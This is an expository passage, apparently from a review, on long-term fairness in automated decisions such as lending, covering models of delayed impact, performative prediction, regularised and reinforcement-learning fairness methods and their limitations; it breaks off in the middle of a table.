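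The result changes when workers have many skills, only some of which they can improve. The firm chooses a weight for each skill in each group. Weights on the improvable skills affect what workers learn, while weights on the fixed skills let the firm adjust its error rates without changing incentives. With enough skills of both kinds, many policies meet all the criteria. "Equal treatment" here means equal rates, since these policies still use different weights for the two groups. The firm must also know how workers will respond. In a simulated labour market, the method came close to perfect fairness on the workers used for training but not on new ones.

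In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) describe a way to equalise base rates and error rates without waiting for the groups to converge. They model behaviour that people can choose, such as complying with tax rules. A person complies if the expected reward exceeds the private cost. The institution first randomises some of its decisions so that error rates are equal, even if it has poorer information about one group. It then sets the *stakes*, the benefit of a favourable decision, separately for each group so that the same share of each complies. With both rates equal, a favourable decision is equally reliable in both groups, although their costs and the quality of the information about them still differ.

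In one example, the cost of compliance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. Without a reward, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. Suppose compliance raises the chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points. If that decision is worth 2 units to the first group and 4 to the second, 84% of each group will comply.

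Penn and Patty prove that closing the gap in compliance between two groups requires unequal stakes when one group's costs of complying are higher throughout the distribution. In other cases equal stakes can close the gap, but sometimes only by punishing compliance. In one example, half of one group and 84% of the other would comply without any reward, and the equal stakes that close the gap reduce compliance to 16% in both.

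The criteria can therefore agree without equal features. Equal base rates can be enough if the institution may treat the groups differently. But where one group's costs are higher throughout, base rates stay equal only while the stakes remain unequal.

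## Why can fairness in every round fail to close the gap?

A bank that meets a fairness criterion in every round may still not bring the groups' scores together over time. Liu and colleagues found that a single fair round can lower the average score of the weaker group. In later models covering many rounds, the same criterion can narrow a gap, widen it or reverse it, depending largely on how approval affects the people who receive it.

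### How much lending helps a group

To find how a policy changes a group's average score, Liu and colleagues add up its effects at each score x:

change in average = sum over x of (share of group at x) × (approval probability at x) × (expected score change at x)

The *outcome curve* plots this change against the group's approval rate, assuming the bank approves applicants with the highest scores first. The curve starts at zero, where nobody gets a loan. It rises while the bank lends to people who can expect to gain and falls once the bank reaches people who can expect to lose.

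Suppose group B has lower scores than in the running example, with 10 people at 700, 20 at 650 and 70 at 600. The bank's profit and the score changes work as before.

| Approval rate in group B | Change in average score | Position on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5.25 | The bank's most profitable choice |
| 30% | +6.75 | The peak |
| 40% | +5.25 | As good as the most profitable choice |
| 75% | 0 | Stagnation |
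| 100% | −3.75 | Decline |

A fairness criterion that moves the approval rate to between 10% and 40% helps the group more than profit maximisation does. Between 40% and 75%, the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would have without the criterion. Liu and colleagues call this *relative harm*. Above 75% the average falls, which they call *active harm*. They prove that a profit-maximising bank never causes active harm if it needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does.

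Group B's position on this curve under demographic parity depends partly on the size of group A. Suppose 80% of group A score 700, 10% score 650 and 10% score 600. If group A is more than twice as large as group B, the bank loses least by approving 80% of both groups, and group B's average falls by 0.75 points. If group A is larger but less than twice as large, the bank's best common rate is 30%, the peak of group B's curve. If group A is smaller, the bank approves only 10% of each group. Group B then gains nothing from the criterion, and group A loses most of its loans.

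Equal opportunity can also lower group B's average score. If group A is much larger, equal opportunity would make the bank approve about 83% of group B, slightly more than demographic parity does, because many of group B's future repayers have a score of 600. Group B's average would then fall by about 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity is the more cautious criterion in another class of cases, including some where the two distributions have the same shape but one is shifted down. They conclude that neither criterion is better in general.

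Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the weaker group. Suppose 30 of its 100 members have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the other 70 have a 0.1 chance, while the stronger group has 50 people at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6. A profit-maximising bank approves only the people at 0.9, who make up 30% of the weaker group and 50% of the stronger. It therefore approves 79% of the people who would repay in the weaker group, but only 60% in the stronger. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise these rates, as equal opportunity requires, is to cut the weaker group's loans from 30 to about 23.

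Liu and colleagues applied the model to American credit scores for Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers, who made up 18% and 82% of the population. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's expected average score. Equal opportunity produced about the same change as profit maximisation, and neither caused a decline. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three policies caused a decline. A bank facing such losses is more selective with white applicants too, so matching their approval rate requires fewer risky loans to Black applicants. These results are calculations based on the assumed score changes described earlier.

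The calculations also assume that the bank reads scores correctly. If it systematically underestimates the weaker group, it lends that group too little to begin with, so a fairness criterion can increase lending to the group by more before it does harm.

### Following the same bank for longer

D'Amour and colleagues extended this lending model to many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). Their software simulates a bank that sees each applicant's score and group before approving or refusing a loan. After each loan, the simulator randomly determines whether the borrower repays and adjusts credit scores (Srinivasan, *ML-fairness-gym*, 2020).

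The simulation compared a profit-maximising bank with one that also had to satisfy equal opportunity. The second bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the weaker group, so that group received many more loans. But the gap in credit scores became wider than under the profit-maximising bank. Srinivasan points out that whether the weaker group was better off depends on whether welfare means a high credit score or access to loans.

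In *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022), the equal-opportunity bank knew the true score distributions and the exact chance of repayment at each score, so poor information can't explain the result. A real lender would have to estimate both.

Several later papers reuse the simulator with changes. *What Hides behind Unfairness* (2024) gives each group a distribution over five scores. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) uses seven scores, with repayment chances rising from 0.3 to 0.9. In a similar lending problem in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), a repayment moves the borrower up one step, a default moves them down one, and a refusal changes nothing. Under these rules, a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment exceeds one half, except at the bottom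 of the scale, where a default can't lower the score any further. Lending to people with the second-lowest of the seven scores, whose chance of repayment is 0.4, would therefore widen the gap if most of them belonged to the weaker group.

The choice of measure also matters. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* follows D'Amour and colleagues in reporting three measures over the whole simulation: the cost of qualifying for a loan, the number of loans to each group, and approval rates among applicants who would repay. A bank can do well on loan numbers and approval rates without narrowing the gap in scores.

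### When approval changes qualification

The harm a policy does to a group in the first round can be temporary. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* reports a simulation with credit data in which a policy at first actively harmed one group, but over time that group reached a better state than the advantaged group had started in.

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* examines where such a process settles. Each person is either qualified or unqualified, and the bank sees only a score that depends on this hidden status. After each decision, a person's status can change, with a probability that depends on the decision, their current status and their group. If k is the average chance that a qualified person stays qualified, and n the average chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified, then

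next share qualified = k × (share qualified) + n × (share unqualified).

If k and n stay fixed, the share settles at n / (n + 1 − k). The bank's approvals affect both numbers, but they may raise or lower them. Approval may give people resources that help them become or stay qualified, which Zhang, Tu and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. It may also give them less reason to make an effort, which they call "lack of motivation".

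For example, a strict bank might approve 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people, while a generous bank might approve 90% and 40%.

| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified person becomes qualified after refusal | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Unqualified person becomes qualified after approval | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qualified person stays qualified after refusal | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Qualified person stays qualified after approval | 0.8 | 0.6 |
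| Final share qualified, strict bank | 50% | 50% |
| Final share qualified, generous bank | 56% | 46% |

A fairness criterion can make the bank more generous to the weaker group, meaning the one with a smaller share of qualified members. Suppose the two groups have the same score distribution among qualified people and the same score distribution among unqualified people, but respond differently to decisions. A profit-maximising bank sets a higher cut-off for the weaker group, because a given score is weaker evidence of qualification there. Under equal opportunity, the bank must use one cut-off for both groups, which is lower than before for the weaker group and higher for the stronger one.

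Zhang and colleagues prove that in this case demographic parity and equal opportunity never widen the final gap if the leg-up effect dominates, and never narrow it if lack of motivation dominates. The weaker group doesn't overtake the stronger one, whichever effect dominates. A gap can remain even when the leg-up effect dominates, because the groups still respond differently to the same decision.

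They also consider groups that respond alike and whose qualified members have similar scores, but whose unqualified members tend to score lower in group B. If the leg-up effect dominates and lending is profitable enough, equal opportunity narrows the gap without letting group B overtake. Equal opportunity sets the same cut-off for both groups, but fewer unqualified people in group B clear it and receive the help that comes with a loan. Demographic parity lowers group B's cut-off further, which may narrow the gap or may leave group A behind.

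A fairness criterion can also create a gap where none would have existed. Zhang and colleagues show that for any score distributions that differ between the groups, there are some response probabilities under which the groups' qualification rates would become equal if the bank only maximised profit. Imposing either criterion in such a case makes the final rates unequal.

Changing the cut-offs cannot close every gap. With the leg-up figures in the table, 33% of the group end up qualified if the bank refuses everyone and 67% if it approves everyone. If the other group's qualified share cannot fall below 70%, no cut-offs will make the two shares equal. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the response probabilities instead, for example by supporting people after a decision.

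A simulation using American credit scores assumed that the leg-up effect dominated. When both racial groups responded alike, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates, while equal opportunity widened the gap in some settings. The gap grew when the simulation gave Black borrowers lower chances of becoming or staying qualified.

Demographic parity looks harmful in one study of American credit scores and helpful in another, mainly because the studies make different assumptions. Liu and colleagues subtract 150 points for each default, so lending to a weak applicant can hurt that applicant. In the other simulation, a loan improves everyone's chance of being qualified in the next round.

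Zhang and colleagues concede that the response probabilities can be extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can reverse a conclusion. They also ran another simulation with data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and tried 125 sets of probabilities in which lack of motivation dominated. In 29% of them, the rates kept oscillating instead of settling under the unconstrained optimal policy.

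### A temporary rule with a lasting effect

Hu and Chen give the strongest theoretical case for optimism. In their model of hiring, a fairness rule at the start of people's careers leads to lasting equality and then becomes unnecessary.

Workers first decide how much to invest in education. They then compete for temporary jobs, and those who get one can later compete for skilled permanent jobs. Firms must hire the same share of each group into temporary jobs, but for permanent jobs they can hire whoever has the best record.

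Education costs less for members of a group with a good reputation, that is, a group in which many members have recently done well at work. If firms demand the same level of education from everyone, workers from the other group need more ability for that education to be worthwhile. Fewer of them enter the market, so their group's reputation stays low and their education costs stay high, even though firms ignore group membership.

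The fairness rule breaks this cycle by making firms lower the educational requirement for the disadvantaged group. Ability has the same distribution in both groups, so the workers who now enter are equally able. Their results improve the group's reputation, and education becomes cheaper for the next generation. Once the groups' reputations are equal, firms hire equal shares of both groups even without the rule.

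In the proof, a difference between the groups in the share of qualified workers produces a smaller difference in good results. That difference then affects reputations and, through them, the share of qualified workers in the next generation. Hu and Chen assume that the effect through reputation doesn't enlarge the difference. If reputation affected the cost of education very strongly, the difference could grow, and the groups might not converge.

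The further claim that the equal outcome leaves some workers better off and nobody worse off holds only in a labour market where firms want more skilled workers than they can find and wages are already at their maximum. In that market, the additional workers from the disadvantaged group don't displace anyone or push wages down. Some workers from the other group lose their place in the temporary market, but the model implies that firms would not have kept them in permanent jobs anyway. The comparison leaves out what they would have earned in the temporary jobs.

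The optimism depends on whom the lower standard admits. In this model, they are as able as the others but have faced higher costs, whereas in the lending model they are more likely to default, and a default makes their position worse. Hu and Chen also do not promise that outcomes will be fair before equality is reached.

Equality may also not last without the rule. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models competition for a limited resource over generations and finds that chance can create gaps between groups even when they start equal and selection is fair and based on merit. If members of a successful group also help one another, the gap quickly becomes persistent.

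### Effects through decisions and around them

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) propose causal graphs as a common framework for models of this kind. An arrow in these graphs means that one variable directly affects another. Group membership can affect scores through the bank's decisions and by other routes, such as an initial disadvantage that carries over into later scores. The groups' scores can be equal only if the effects through the decisions cancel the others.

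In Hu, Wu and Zhang's lending graph, arrows run from the applicant's score and group membership to the bank's decision. Banning direct use of group membership removes the second arrow, so the bank can influence the gap only by how it treats each score. Lending to people with higher scores usually widens the gap, because it gives the stronger group more loans and more chances to improve.

The original bank example shows how little room remains. Let a, b and c be the approval probabilities at 700, 650 and 600, the same for both groups. One round raises group A's average by 31.5a + 1.5b − 3c points and group B's by 10.5a + 3b − 6c. The change in the gap is therefore

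21a − 1.5b + 3c.

If the bank never favours a lower score over a higher one, b is at most a, and the gap grows by at least 19.5a points. Any such rule therefore widens the gap in the first round unless the bank refuses everyone at 700, which means refusing everyone else too. Even if the bank may favour lower scores, it can narrow the gap by at most 1.5 points, and to do that it would have to lend to everyone at 650 and nobody else, at a loss of 30 units.

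More rounds don't necessarily close the gap. Under a fixed cut-off at 700, people who start at 650 or 600 stay where they are. Borrowers start at 700 and move up 75 or down 150 points at a time, so they never land on either of those scores. If nothing else changes, 40% of group B and 20% of group A will remain at 650 forever, and the same shares will remain at 600. The distributions therefore never become equal, even though the bank treats people with equal scores equally in every round.

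A group-blind policy can close the gap if the bank lends widely enough for people to move between all the scores and the groups respond alike, because the influence of their starting positions can then fade. The conflict is harder to avoid when refusals trap people at low scores or when outside conditions keep pushing the groups apart.

Using group membership gives the bank more options, but they are difficult ones. In the first round, the bank can raise group B's average by at most 13.5 points, by lending to everyone in the group at 650 or above. If it also lends to all 60 people at 700 in group A, that group's average rises by 31.5 points. The bank could stop the gap from growing by refusing about 34 of those 60 people.

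Such a policy treats people with the same score very differently, so it does badly on direct discrimination, the measure that Hu, Wu and Zhang penalise. Group A's rule would approve about 9% of group B, while group B's own rule approves 60%, a difference of 51 percentage points. A strict limit on this difference would rule out the policy, which the law may also restrict.

The measure can miss unequal treatment because differences at one score can offset differences at another. Suppose the bank lends to everyone at 700 in group B and to nobody else in that group, while in group A it refuses everyone at 700 and lends to half of those at 600. Applied to group B, each rule would approve 20% of people, so the measured difference is zero. Yet the bank treats the groups in opposite ways at 700, and the gap in average scores shrinks from 30 points to 18.

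Hu, Wu and Zhang look for a compromise by training models with DeepLF, which penalises both the gap in later features and direct use of group membership. They compared it with ordinary models trained to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity, using one synthetic lending dataset and one that extends real Taiwanese credit records by simulation. Over ten simulated steps, the ordinary models were more accurate than DeepLF, but the feature gap showed no clear downward trend under either criterion.

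## How do regularised models trade one kind of fairness against the other?

DeepLF is a regularised model, which means that its training objective includes penalties for unfairness, each with its own weight. The weights determine how much accuracy or profit the model gives up for fairness, and how much of one kind of fairness it gives up for another.

Consider two policies for the bank in the running example. The single cut-off at 700 earns 40 units and leaves the groups' average scores 51 points apart, but it treats people with the same score alike. The alternative is to refuse everyone in group A and lend to the 20 people at 700 in group B and half of the 40 at 650. This earns nothing and reduces the gap to 18 points. It also involves 40 percentage points of direct discrimination, because group B's rule approves 40% of group B and group A's rule would approve nobody. With a penalty of w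 for each point of the score gap and v for each percentage point of direct discrimination, the totals are

- single cut-off: 40 − 51w
- separate rules: −18w − 40v

The bank switches to separate rules once w exceeds about 1.2 if v is zero, or about 2.4 if v is 1. The more heavily the designer penalises unequal treatment now, the more heavily they must weight the later gap to change the bank's decisions.

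### Learning from recorded histories

Hu and Zhang (2022) developed an earlier method of this kind in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*. They start with records of a population over several time steps and a causal graph of how group membership, features and decisions affect one another. Their objective is a weighted sum of three losses, with weights that add up to 1.

- The *utility loss* measures how badly the model predicts recorded outcomes, such as repayment.
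- The *long-term loss* concerns decisions at a chosen late step. It compares approval rates for the features that each group would have by then if the bank had used the model from the start. The model treats everyone as a member of the disadvantaged group in this calculation, so any difference comes from the features.
- The *short-term loss* measures direct discrimination at each step.

This version of short-term fairness is narrower than demographic parity or equal opportunity. The single cut-off at 700 satisfies it perfectly, even though it approves the groups at different rates. The method can also restrict features that are proxies for group membership.

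The long-term gap here is the difference between groups in the decisions they receive, not in their features. A model can reduce it by bringing the groups' features closer together or by relying less on features. For example, a lottery that approves half of all applicants has no long-term gap, however far apart the groups' scores are.

Hu and Zhang first set upper limits on both gaps, then replace the limits with penalties, which makes the problem easier to solve. They acknowledge that the resulting model may exceed the limits a user asked for.

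### Retraining on a population that moves

Most training methods assume the data stay the same while the model changes, but here the features at the late step depend on the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

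Hu and Zhang deal with this through *repeated risk minimisation*, a procedure that Perdomo and colleagues analysed:

1. Train a first model on the recorded data.
2. Simulate both groups up to the late step, using the current model's decisions and updating people's features after each one.
3. Hold the simulated data fixed and train a new model to minimise the weighted loss.
4. Stop if the new model's parameters are almost the same as the old ones. Otherwise, return to step 2.

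If the procedure settles, the final model is *performatively stable*. It has the lowest loss on the population that it produces, so retraining would not change it. But another model might have a lower loss on the population which that other model would produce.

A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to lending, illustrates the difference. Suppose half of the applicants have a feature of +1 and half have −1, and the bank forecasts a repayment chance of 0.5 + θ × feature. Applicants with higher forecasts get better loan terms, which make them more likely to repay, so the true chance is 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.1θ) × feature. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.22, and settles at about 0.222. The average squared error is smallest at θ = 0.25, because forecasts further from 0.5 make repayment easier to predict. Retraining doesn't reach 0.25 because it treats the current repayment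 chances as fixed.

Hu and Zhang's fairness penalty has the same limitation. Step 3 holds the simulated features fixed, so a new model can reduce the long-term loss only by deciding differently about people with those features. The loss doesn't count whether the model's lending would bring the groups' features closer in the next simulation. The features may still converge, but only as a side effect.

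*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that stable models can have severe polarising effects and much larger losses for one group than for another. Common fairness penalties can help, but they can also fail and prevent retraining from settling on a stable model.

### The condition for settling

Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities. The *sensitivity* ε is the furthest that the data distribution can move, in 1-Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the model's parameters. The *smoothness* constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and the *convexity* constant γ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves upwards. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if two different models are each retrained once, then

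distance between the new models ≤ (ε × β / γ) × distance between the old models.

Retraining therefore settles if ε < γ/β. Hu and Zhang cite this theorem but invert the ratio, writing ε < β/γ, and the error carries over into their own theorem. Since β is never smaller than γ, the printed condition is too lenient. If β is 10 and γ is 1, it allows a sensitivity of up to 10, while the correct limit is 0.1.

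Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle when ε reaches γ/β. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes γ/β as a sharp threshold for gradient descent, and a later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), gives the same condition for repeated risk minimisation. In an extreme case from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

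The corrected condition is hard to meet over long periods. Hu and Zhang show that the sensitivity at step t is at most 2mc(t − 1), where m is the largest distance between two feature values and c measures how strongly features respond to a change in the model. If m is 1 and γ/β is 0.1, the guarantee requires c to be below 0.0125 for five steps and below about 0.0026 for twenty. Hu and Zhang acknowledge that even their own, more lenient criterion may be hard to meet in practice. In their simulations, the procedure settled when features did not respond too strongly to decisions. The error therefore weakens the theoretical guarantee but does not change the experimental results.

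### Results on simulated loans

Hu and Zhang tested the method on two datasets. One is a synthetic history of 5,000 loan applicants over five steps, with the two groups' starting features drawn from different bell curves. The other starts with 3,000 real Taiwanese credit card records, with two features each, and extends them to four steps by simulation. Both rely on the usual assumptions about the effects of repayments, defaults and refusals. In the synthetic data, one group's features also rise by 1.0 at every step and the other's by 0.2, whatever the bank decides.

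The comparison models are three logistic regressions that treat all the steps as one fixed dataset. One has no fairness constraint, one must satisfy demographic parity, and another must satisfy equal opportunity. The table gives the results at the final step.

| Model | Accuracy, synthetic | Long-term gap, synthetic | Short-term gap, synthetic | Accuracy, Taiwan | Long-term gap, Taiwan | Short-term gap, Taiwan |
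|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.917 | 0.340 | 0.174 | 0.816 | 0.433 | 0.012 |
| Demographic parity | 0.725 | 0.481 | 0.232 | 0.841 | 0.397 | 0.069 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.814 | 0.352 | 0.020 | 0.813 | 0.295 | 0.078 |
| Hu and Zhang | 0.692 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.687 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

On the synthetic data, the method almost eliminates a long-term gap of 34 percentage points, but the share of decisions that don't match the applicant's simulated repayment rises from about 8% to 31%. The improvement also takes time. On the Taiwanese data, the method's long-term gap at the first step is 0.064, larger than the unconstrained model's 0.038.

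The demographic parity model has the largest gaps on the synthetic data, but this may partly reflect how Hu and Zhang measure fairness. A model can equalise approval rates by giving one group a bonus that offsets its weaker features. Hu and Zhang measure the two effects separately and count both as unfair, even if they cancel out. At the first step, this model's long-term gap was 0.180 and its short-term gap was 0.212. The published figures don't show the direction of each gap, but if the two ran in opposite directions, overall approval rates were nearly equal. By the fifth step, the short-term gap of 0.232 could have offset only about half of the long-term gap of 0.481.

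A more serious limitation is that Hu and Zhang don't report the distance between the groups' features. The automatic increases in the synthetic data raise one group's features by 0.8 relative to the other's at every step. The method may have offset this through lending, or it may have learned to rely less on features. Its accuracy fell from 0.801 to 0.692 over the five steps, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it. The method was also trained using the exact rule by which features change, which a real bank wouldn't have.

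### Choosing the weights

Repeated risk minimisation updates the population for the two fairness losses, but Hu and Zhang always calculate the utility loss on the original records. The trade-off a designer sees on those records may therefore differ from the one the bank later faces.

Valdrighi and colleagues study this problem with a simpler objective, (1 − λ) × the bank's loss + λ × unfairness. They measure unfairness using refusals, not feature distributions. They compare policies with different values of λ after each policy has changed its own population, and find that a higher λ can be better for both the bank and applicants.

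One of their results concerns a fairness measure that never lowers any group's approval rate. The result depends on disadvantaged applicants for whom the bank is indifferent between lending and refusing. If a loan leaves these applicants in a state that costs the bank less in the next round than a refusal would, then every fairness weight below some positive level is a poor choice, because a higher weight would be at least as good on both counts and strictly better on one. If the measure can also lower the advantaged group's approval rate, the same result requires the bank's gain on the disadvantaged group to outweigh its loss on the advantaged group.

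A bank that measures success by accuracy can appear to do better when applicants become less qualified. If lending pushes people from the middle of the qualification scale, where repayment is uncertain, to the bottom, their repayment becomes easier to predict. A rise in accuracy after deployment therefore doesn't show that a policy has helped anyone to qualify.

### Penalising the distance between features

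DeepLF, the method of Hu, Wu and Zhang, replaces the long-term gap in decisions with a gap in features. It minimises

λ₁ × feature distance at step T + λ₂ × prediction loss + λ₃ × average direct discrimination,

where the feature distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the groups. To save computation, the experiments use an approximation called the Sinkhorn distance. Training has three phases:

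1. A neural network learns to imitate the decisions in the historical records, with no fairness requirement.
2. A second network, the *generator*, learns to simulate how features change. It receives a person's group, starting features and decisions, along with random noise, and produces features for the following steps. A third network tries to tell these histories from real ones, and the generator learns to make that harder.
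3. A new decision model takes the place of the imitation model inside the generator. The generator produces the histories that would follow from the new model's decisions, and the training algorithm adjusts the decision model to reduce the weighted objective. The generator itself no longer changes.

The second phase does not require the exact rule for how features change, but it assumes that the causal graph is correct, that there are no hidden common causes, and that features keep responding to decisions in the same way.

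Hu, Wu and Zhang describe the third phase as *repeated gradient descent*, which Perdomo and colleagues define as taking one small training step on each new population. The data stay fixed during each step. The feature distance depends on the decision model only through the data, so the penalty would then have no effect on training. For the penalty to work, the algorithm must also calculate how changing the decision model would change the generated features, which a neural generator makes possible.

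DeepLF can therefore aim directly for a smaller feature gap, which Hu and Zhang's retraining cannot do, but the convergence theorem for repeated gradient descent no longer applies. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, and a neural network's loss generally isn't convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that repeated retraining can converge without convexity, but under different assumptions about how the data respond to the model.

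### Testing a model in its own simulator

Hu, Wu and Zhang needed records that follow the same people over time, which common fairness datasets don't provide. Their synthetic dataset, SimLoan, and their Taiwanese dataset each have 10,000 people and ten time steps. SimLoan has six features per person.

The results, published as charts, come from five runs of each test. DeepLF's feature distance and direct discrimination were similar to or lower than those of Hu and Zhang's earlier method, and much lower than those of models with ordinary fairness constraints or none. The results were similar when the new model took over at step 10 and ran to step 19.

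A serious weakness of these results is that Hu, Wu and Zhang used the generator from DeepLF's own second phase to simulate what each model would do after deployment. If the generator misjudges how features respond to loans, DeepLF trains on that error and the test repeats it, so a policy that closes the gap only in the generator would still pass. They could have run an independent test on SimLoan, because they had written the rules that produced its data. They gave those rules to Hu and Zhang's method for training, which may have put it at a disadvantage, because it was then tested under the generator's approximation of them.

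Accuracy here means the share of decisions that agree with the imitation model from the first phase, so a model scores well by repeating what past decision-makers did. DeepLF's lower accuracy means that its decisions depart more from past practice, but it doesn't measure how much money a bank would lose.

### One policy and a chosen resting point

DeepLF is trained to make the gap small at step T, but its objective does not keep the gap small afterwards. Rateike and colleagues instead look for a single policy under which the population reaches a fair distribution and stays there.

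Suppose there are only two credit bands, and in each round 30% of the people in the low band move up and 10% of those in the high band move down. The share in the high band approaches 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. Over the first three rounds, the share rises to 30%, 48% and 59% in a group that starts with nobody in the high band, and falls to 90%, 84% and 80% in a group that starts with everyone there. Two groups with the same rates therefore converge, however far apart they start. If only 20% of one group's low band moves up each round, that group settles at 67%, and the bank would have to change its lending to raise the rate at which its members move up.

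As described earlier, there is a single resting point if people can eventually get from any score to any other, scores don't follow a fixed cycle, and the probabilities of moving between scores stay the same. A fixed cut-off at 700 breaks the first condition because refused applicants' scores never change.

The designer searches for a policy that meets these conditions and whose resting point satisfies a chosen fairness constraint. If no such policy exists, the search finds none, and the designer learns that the goal is out of reach under the assumed rules. A regularised model always produces some compromise, even if a large gap remains, so the designer gets no such warning.

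In the simulations, convergence follows largely from the assumptions. Whatever the bank decides, everyone has at least a 3% chance of moving to any other credit band in each round, so nobody stays in one band permanently. Rateike and colleagues say that a default leaves the score unchanged, but in their table of probabilities, 90% of defaulters move to the lowest band. The main experiments target equal opportunity instead of equal features.

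A target for the population can also produce very unfair decisions. In one simulation, applicants who were refused improved their own scores, and the policy had to maximise the population's ability to repay without losing money. The policy refused every white applicant. An earlier version of the paper by Rateike and colleagues reports another simulation, in which a policy with the same aim was fairer than an equal-opportunity policy for about 40 steps and then became highly unfair.

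### The case against changing the policy

Rateike and colleagues criticise methods that deploy a policy, observe its effects and then revise it. Learning this way is slow when outcomes take years to appear. Students typically graduate three to six years after admission, and loans can run for up to 30 years. In the meantime, people live under inferior policies. Two applicants with identical features may also receive different decisions because one applied before an update, which Rateike and colleagues argue can undermine trust.

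The objection does not apply to retraining inside a simulator. Hu and Zhang's method and DeepLF both finish training before deployment and then use one fixed model, so they avoid the delay, but their results depend on the quality of the simulation.

Rateike and colleagues' results show why some updating may still be worthwhile. They simulated repeated bail decisions using COMPAS data and allowed an equal-opportunity gap of at most 0.01. With the true probabilities, the policy's gap at the resting point was 0.009. When they estimated the probabilities from historical records, the gap was 0.070, seven times the limit. Starting from that estimate and updating the policy over ten rounds of new data reduced the gap to 0.010, with almost no change in utility. Updating without starting from historical records left a gap of 0.080.

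A fixed policy can also be unfair for many rounds before the population settles. Rateike and colleagues suggest subsidies for this period. In the two-band example, a one-time subsidy that moved everyone into the high band would help at once, but the share in that band would still drift back to 75%. The bank could use subsidies to reduce unfairness in the early rounds without changing the long-term result. But the subsidies have to fit the situation. When the researchers changed three simulated populations' scores at the third step, two moved towards fairness, while the third moved away from it and took longer to settle.

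## How does pre-processing keep each round fair while the gap is reduced?

A regularised model can become less fair in the short term if that improves another part of its objective enough. Hu, Lear and Zhang argue that this may not be acceptable where the law requires fair decisions at every step, including while a policy is still learning. Their method, F-PPO (Fair Proximal Policy Optimization), therefore handles short-term and long-term fairness separately. It replaces some unfair decisions with fairer ones before the policy learns from them, and it uses bonuses and penalties to reduce the gap in features.

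### How the policy learns

F-PPO builds on *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO judges each decision by its *advantage*:

advantage = expected total reward after this decision − expected total reward under the current policy

Suppose the bank's policy approves an applicant with a score of 700 with probability 0.6, and ignore later rounds. A loan earns 0.5 units on average and a refusal earns nothing, so the policy earns 0.3 units on average. Approval has an advantage of 0.2 and refusal has an advantage of −0.3. PPO raises the probability of decisions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Since the bank doesn't know these averages in advance, a second neural network learns to estimate what the policy earns from each state.

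These estimates come from a limited batch of decisions, and a large update based on a bad estimate could ruin a good policy. PPO therefore divides the new probability of each recorded decision by the old one, and stops counting improvements once this ratio passes a set limit. If the limit is a 20% increase, raising the approval probability from 0.6 to 0.72 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing.

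### Swapping unfair decisions

At each step, the program draws a decision at random from the policy's probabilities. *Action massaging* then replaces the drawn decision with the one that leaves the smallest short-term gap. The replacement must have nearly the same probability as the original:

|probability of drawn decision − probability of replacement| < τ

For a loan with approval probability p, the difference between the probabilities of approval and rejection is |2p − 1|. If the threshold τ is 0.2, a swap is possible only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Hu, Lear and Zhang use this limit to protect the bank's profit, assuming that a swap costs the bank little when approval and rejection are about equally likely.

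In the loan simulation, the short-term gap is the difference in equal opportunity between groups over the most recent 300 applicants. *Towards Long-term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu, 2023) calculates each group's rate by dividing its number of successful loans by the number of its applicants who would repay, including those the bank refused.

Suppose 120 recent applicants in group A and 105 in group B would repay, and the bank approved 90 (75%) and 63 (60%) of them. Another applicant from group B who would repay now applies. The policy approves with probability 0.45 and refuses with probability 0.55, and the sampled decision is a refusal. If we ignore the oldest applicant, who drops out of the window, a refusal would widen the gap from 15 to 15.6 percentage points and a loan would narrow it to 14.6. Because the two probabilities differ by 0.1, action massaging grants the loan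 if τ is above 0.1.

Action massaging can also change an approval to a refusal. If the next applicant who would repay came from group A, refusing the loan would narrow the original gap to 14.4 points. Like a penalty on the difference in approval rates, the method can make a round fairer by reducing lending to the stronger group.

The formula depends on which refused applicants would have repaid, which is known in a simulator but which a bank never finds out. Taken literally, the formula also requires knowing in advance whether the current applicant will repay, because approving or refusing a future defaulter changes neither number in the fraction. Action massaging would then add loans only for applicants who will repay, and no real lender could choose that accurately.

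### A limit that fades away

The threshold for loans changes during training. It stays at zero until iteration 17, so that the policy can start learning without interference, and then follows

τ = 1 − 0.985^(i − 17),

where i is the number of the iteration.

| Iteration | Threshold τ | Approval probabilities that allow a swap |
|---|---|---|
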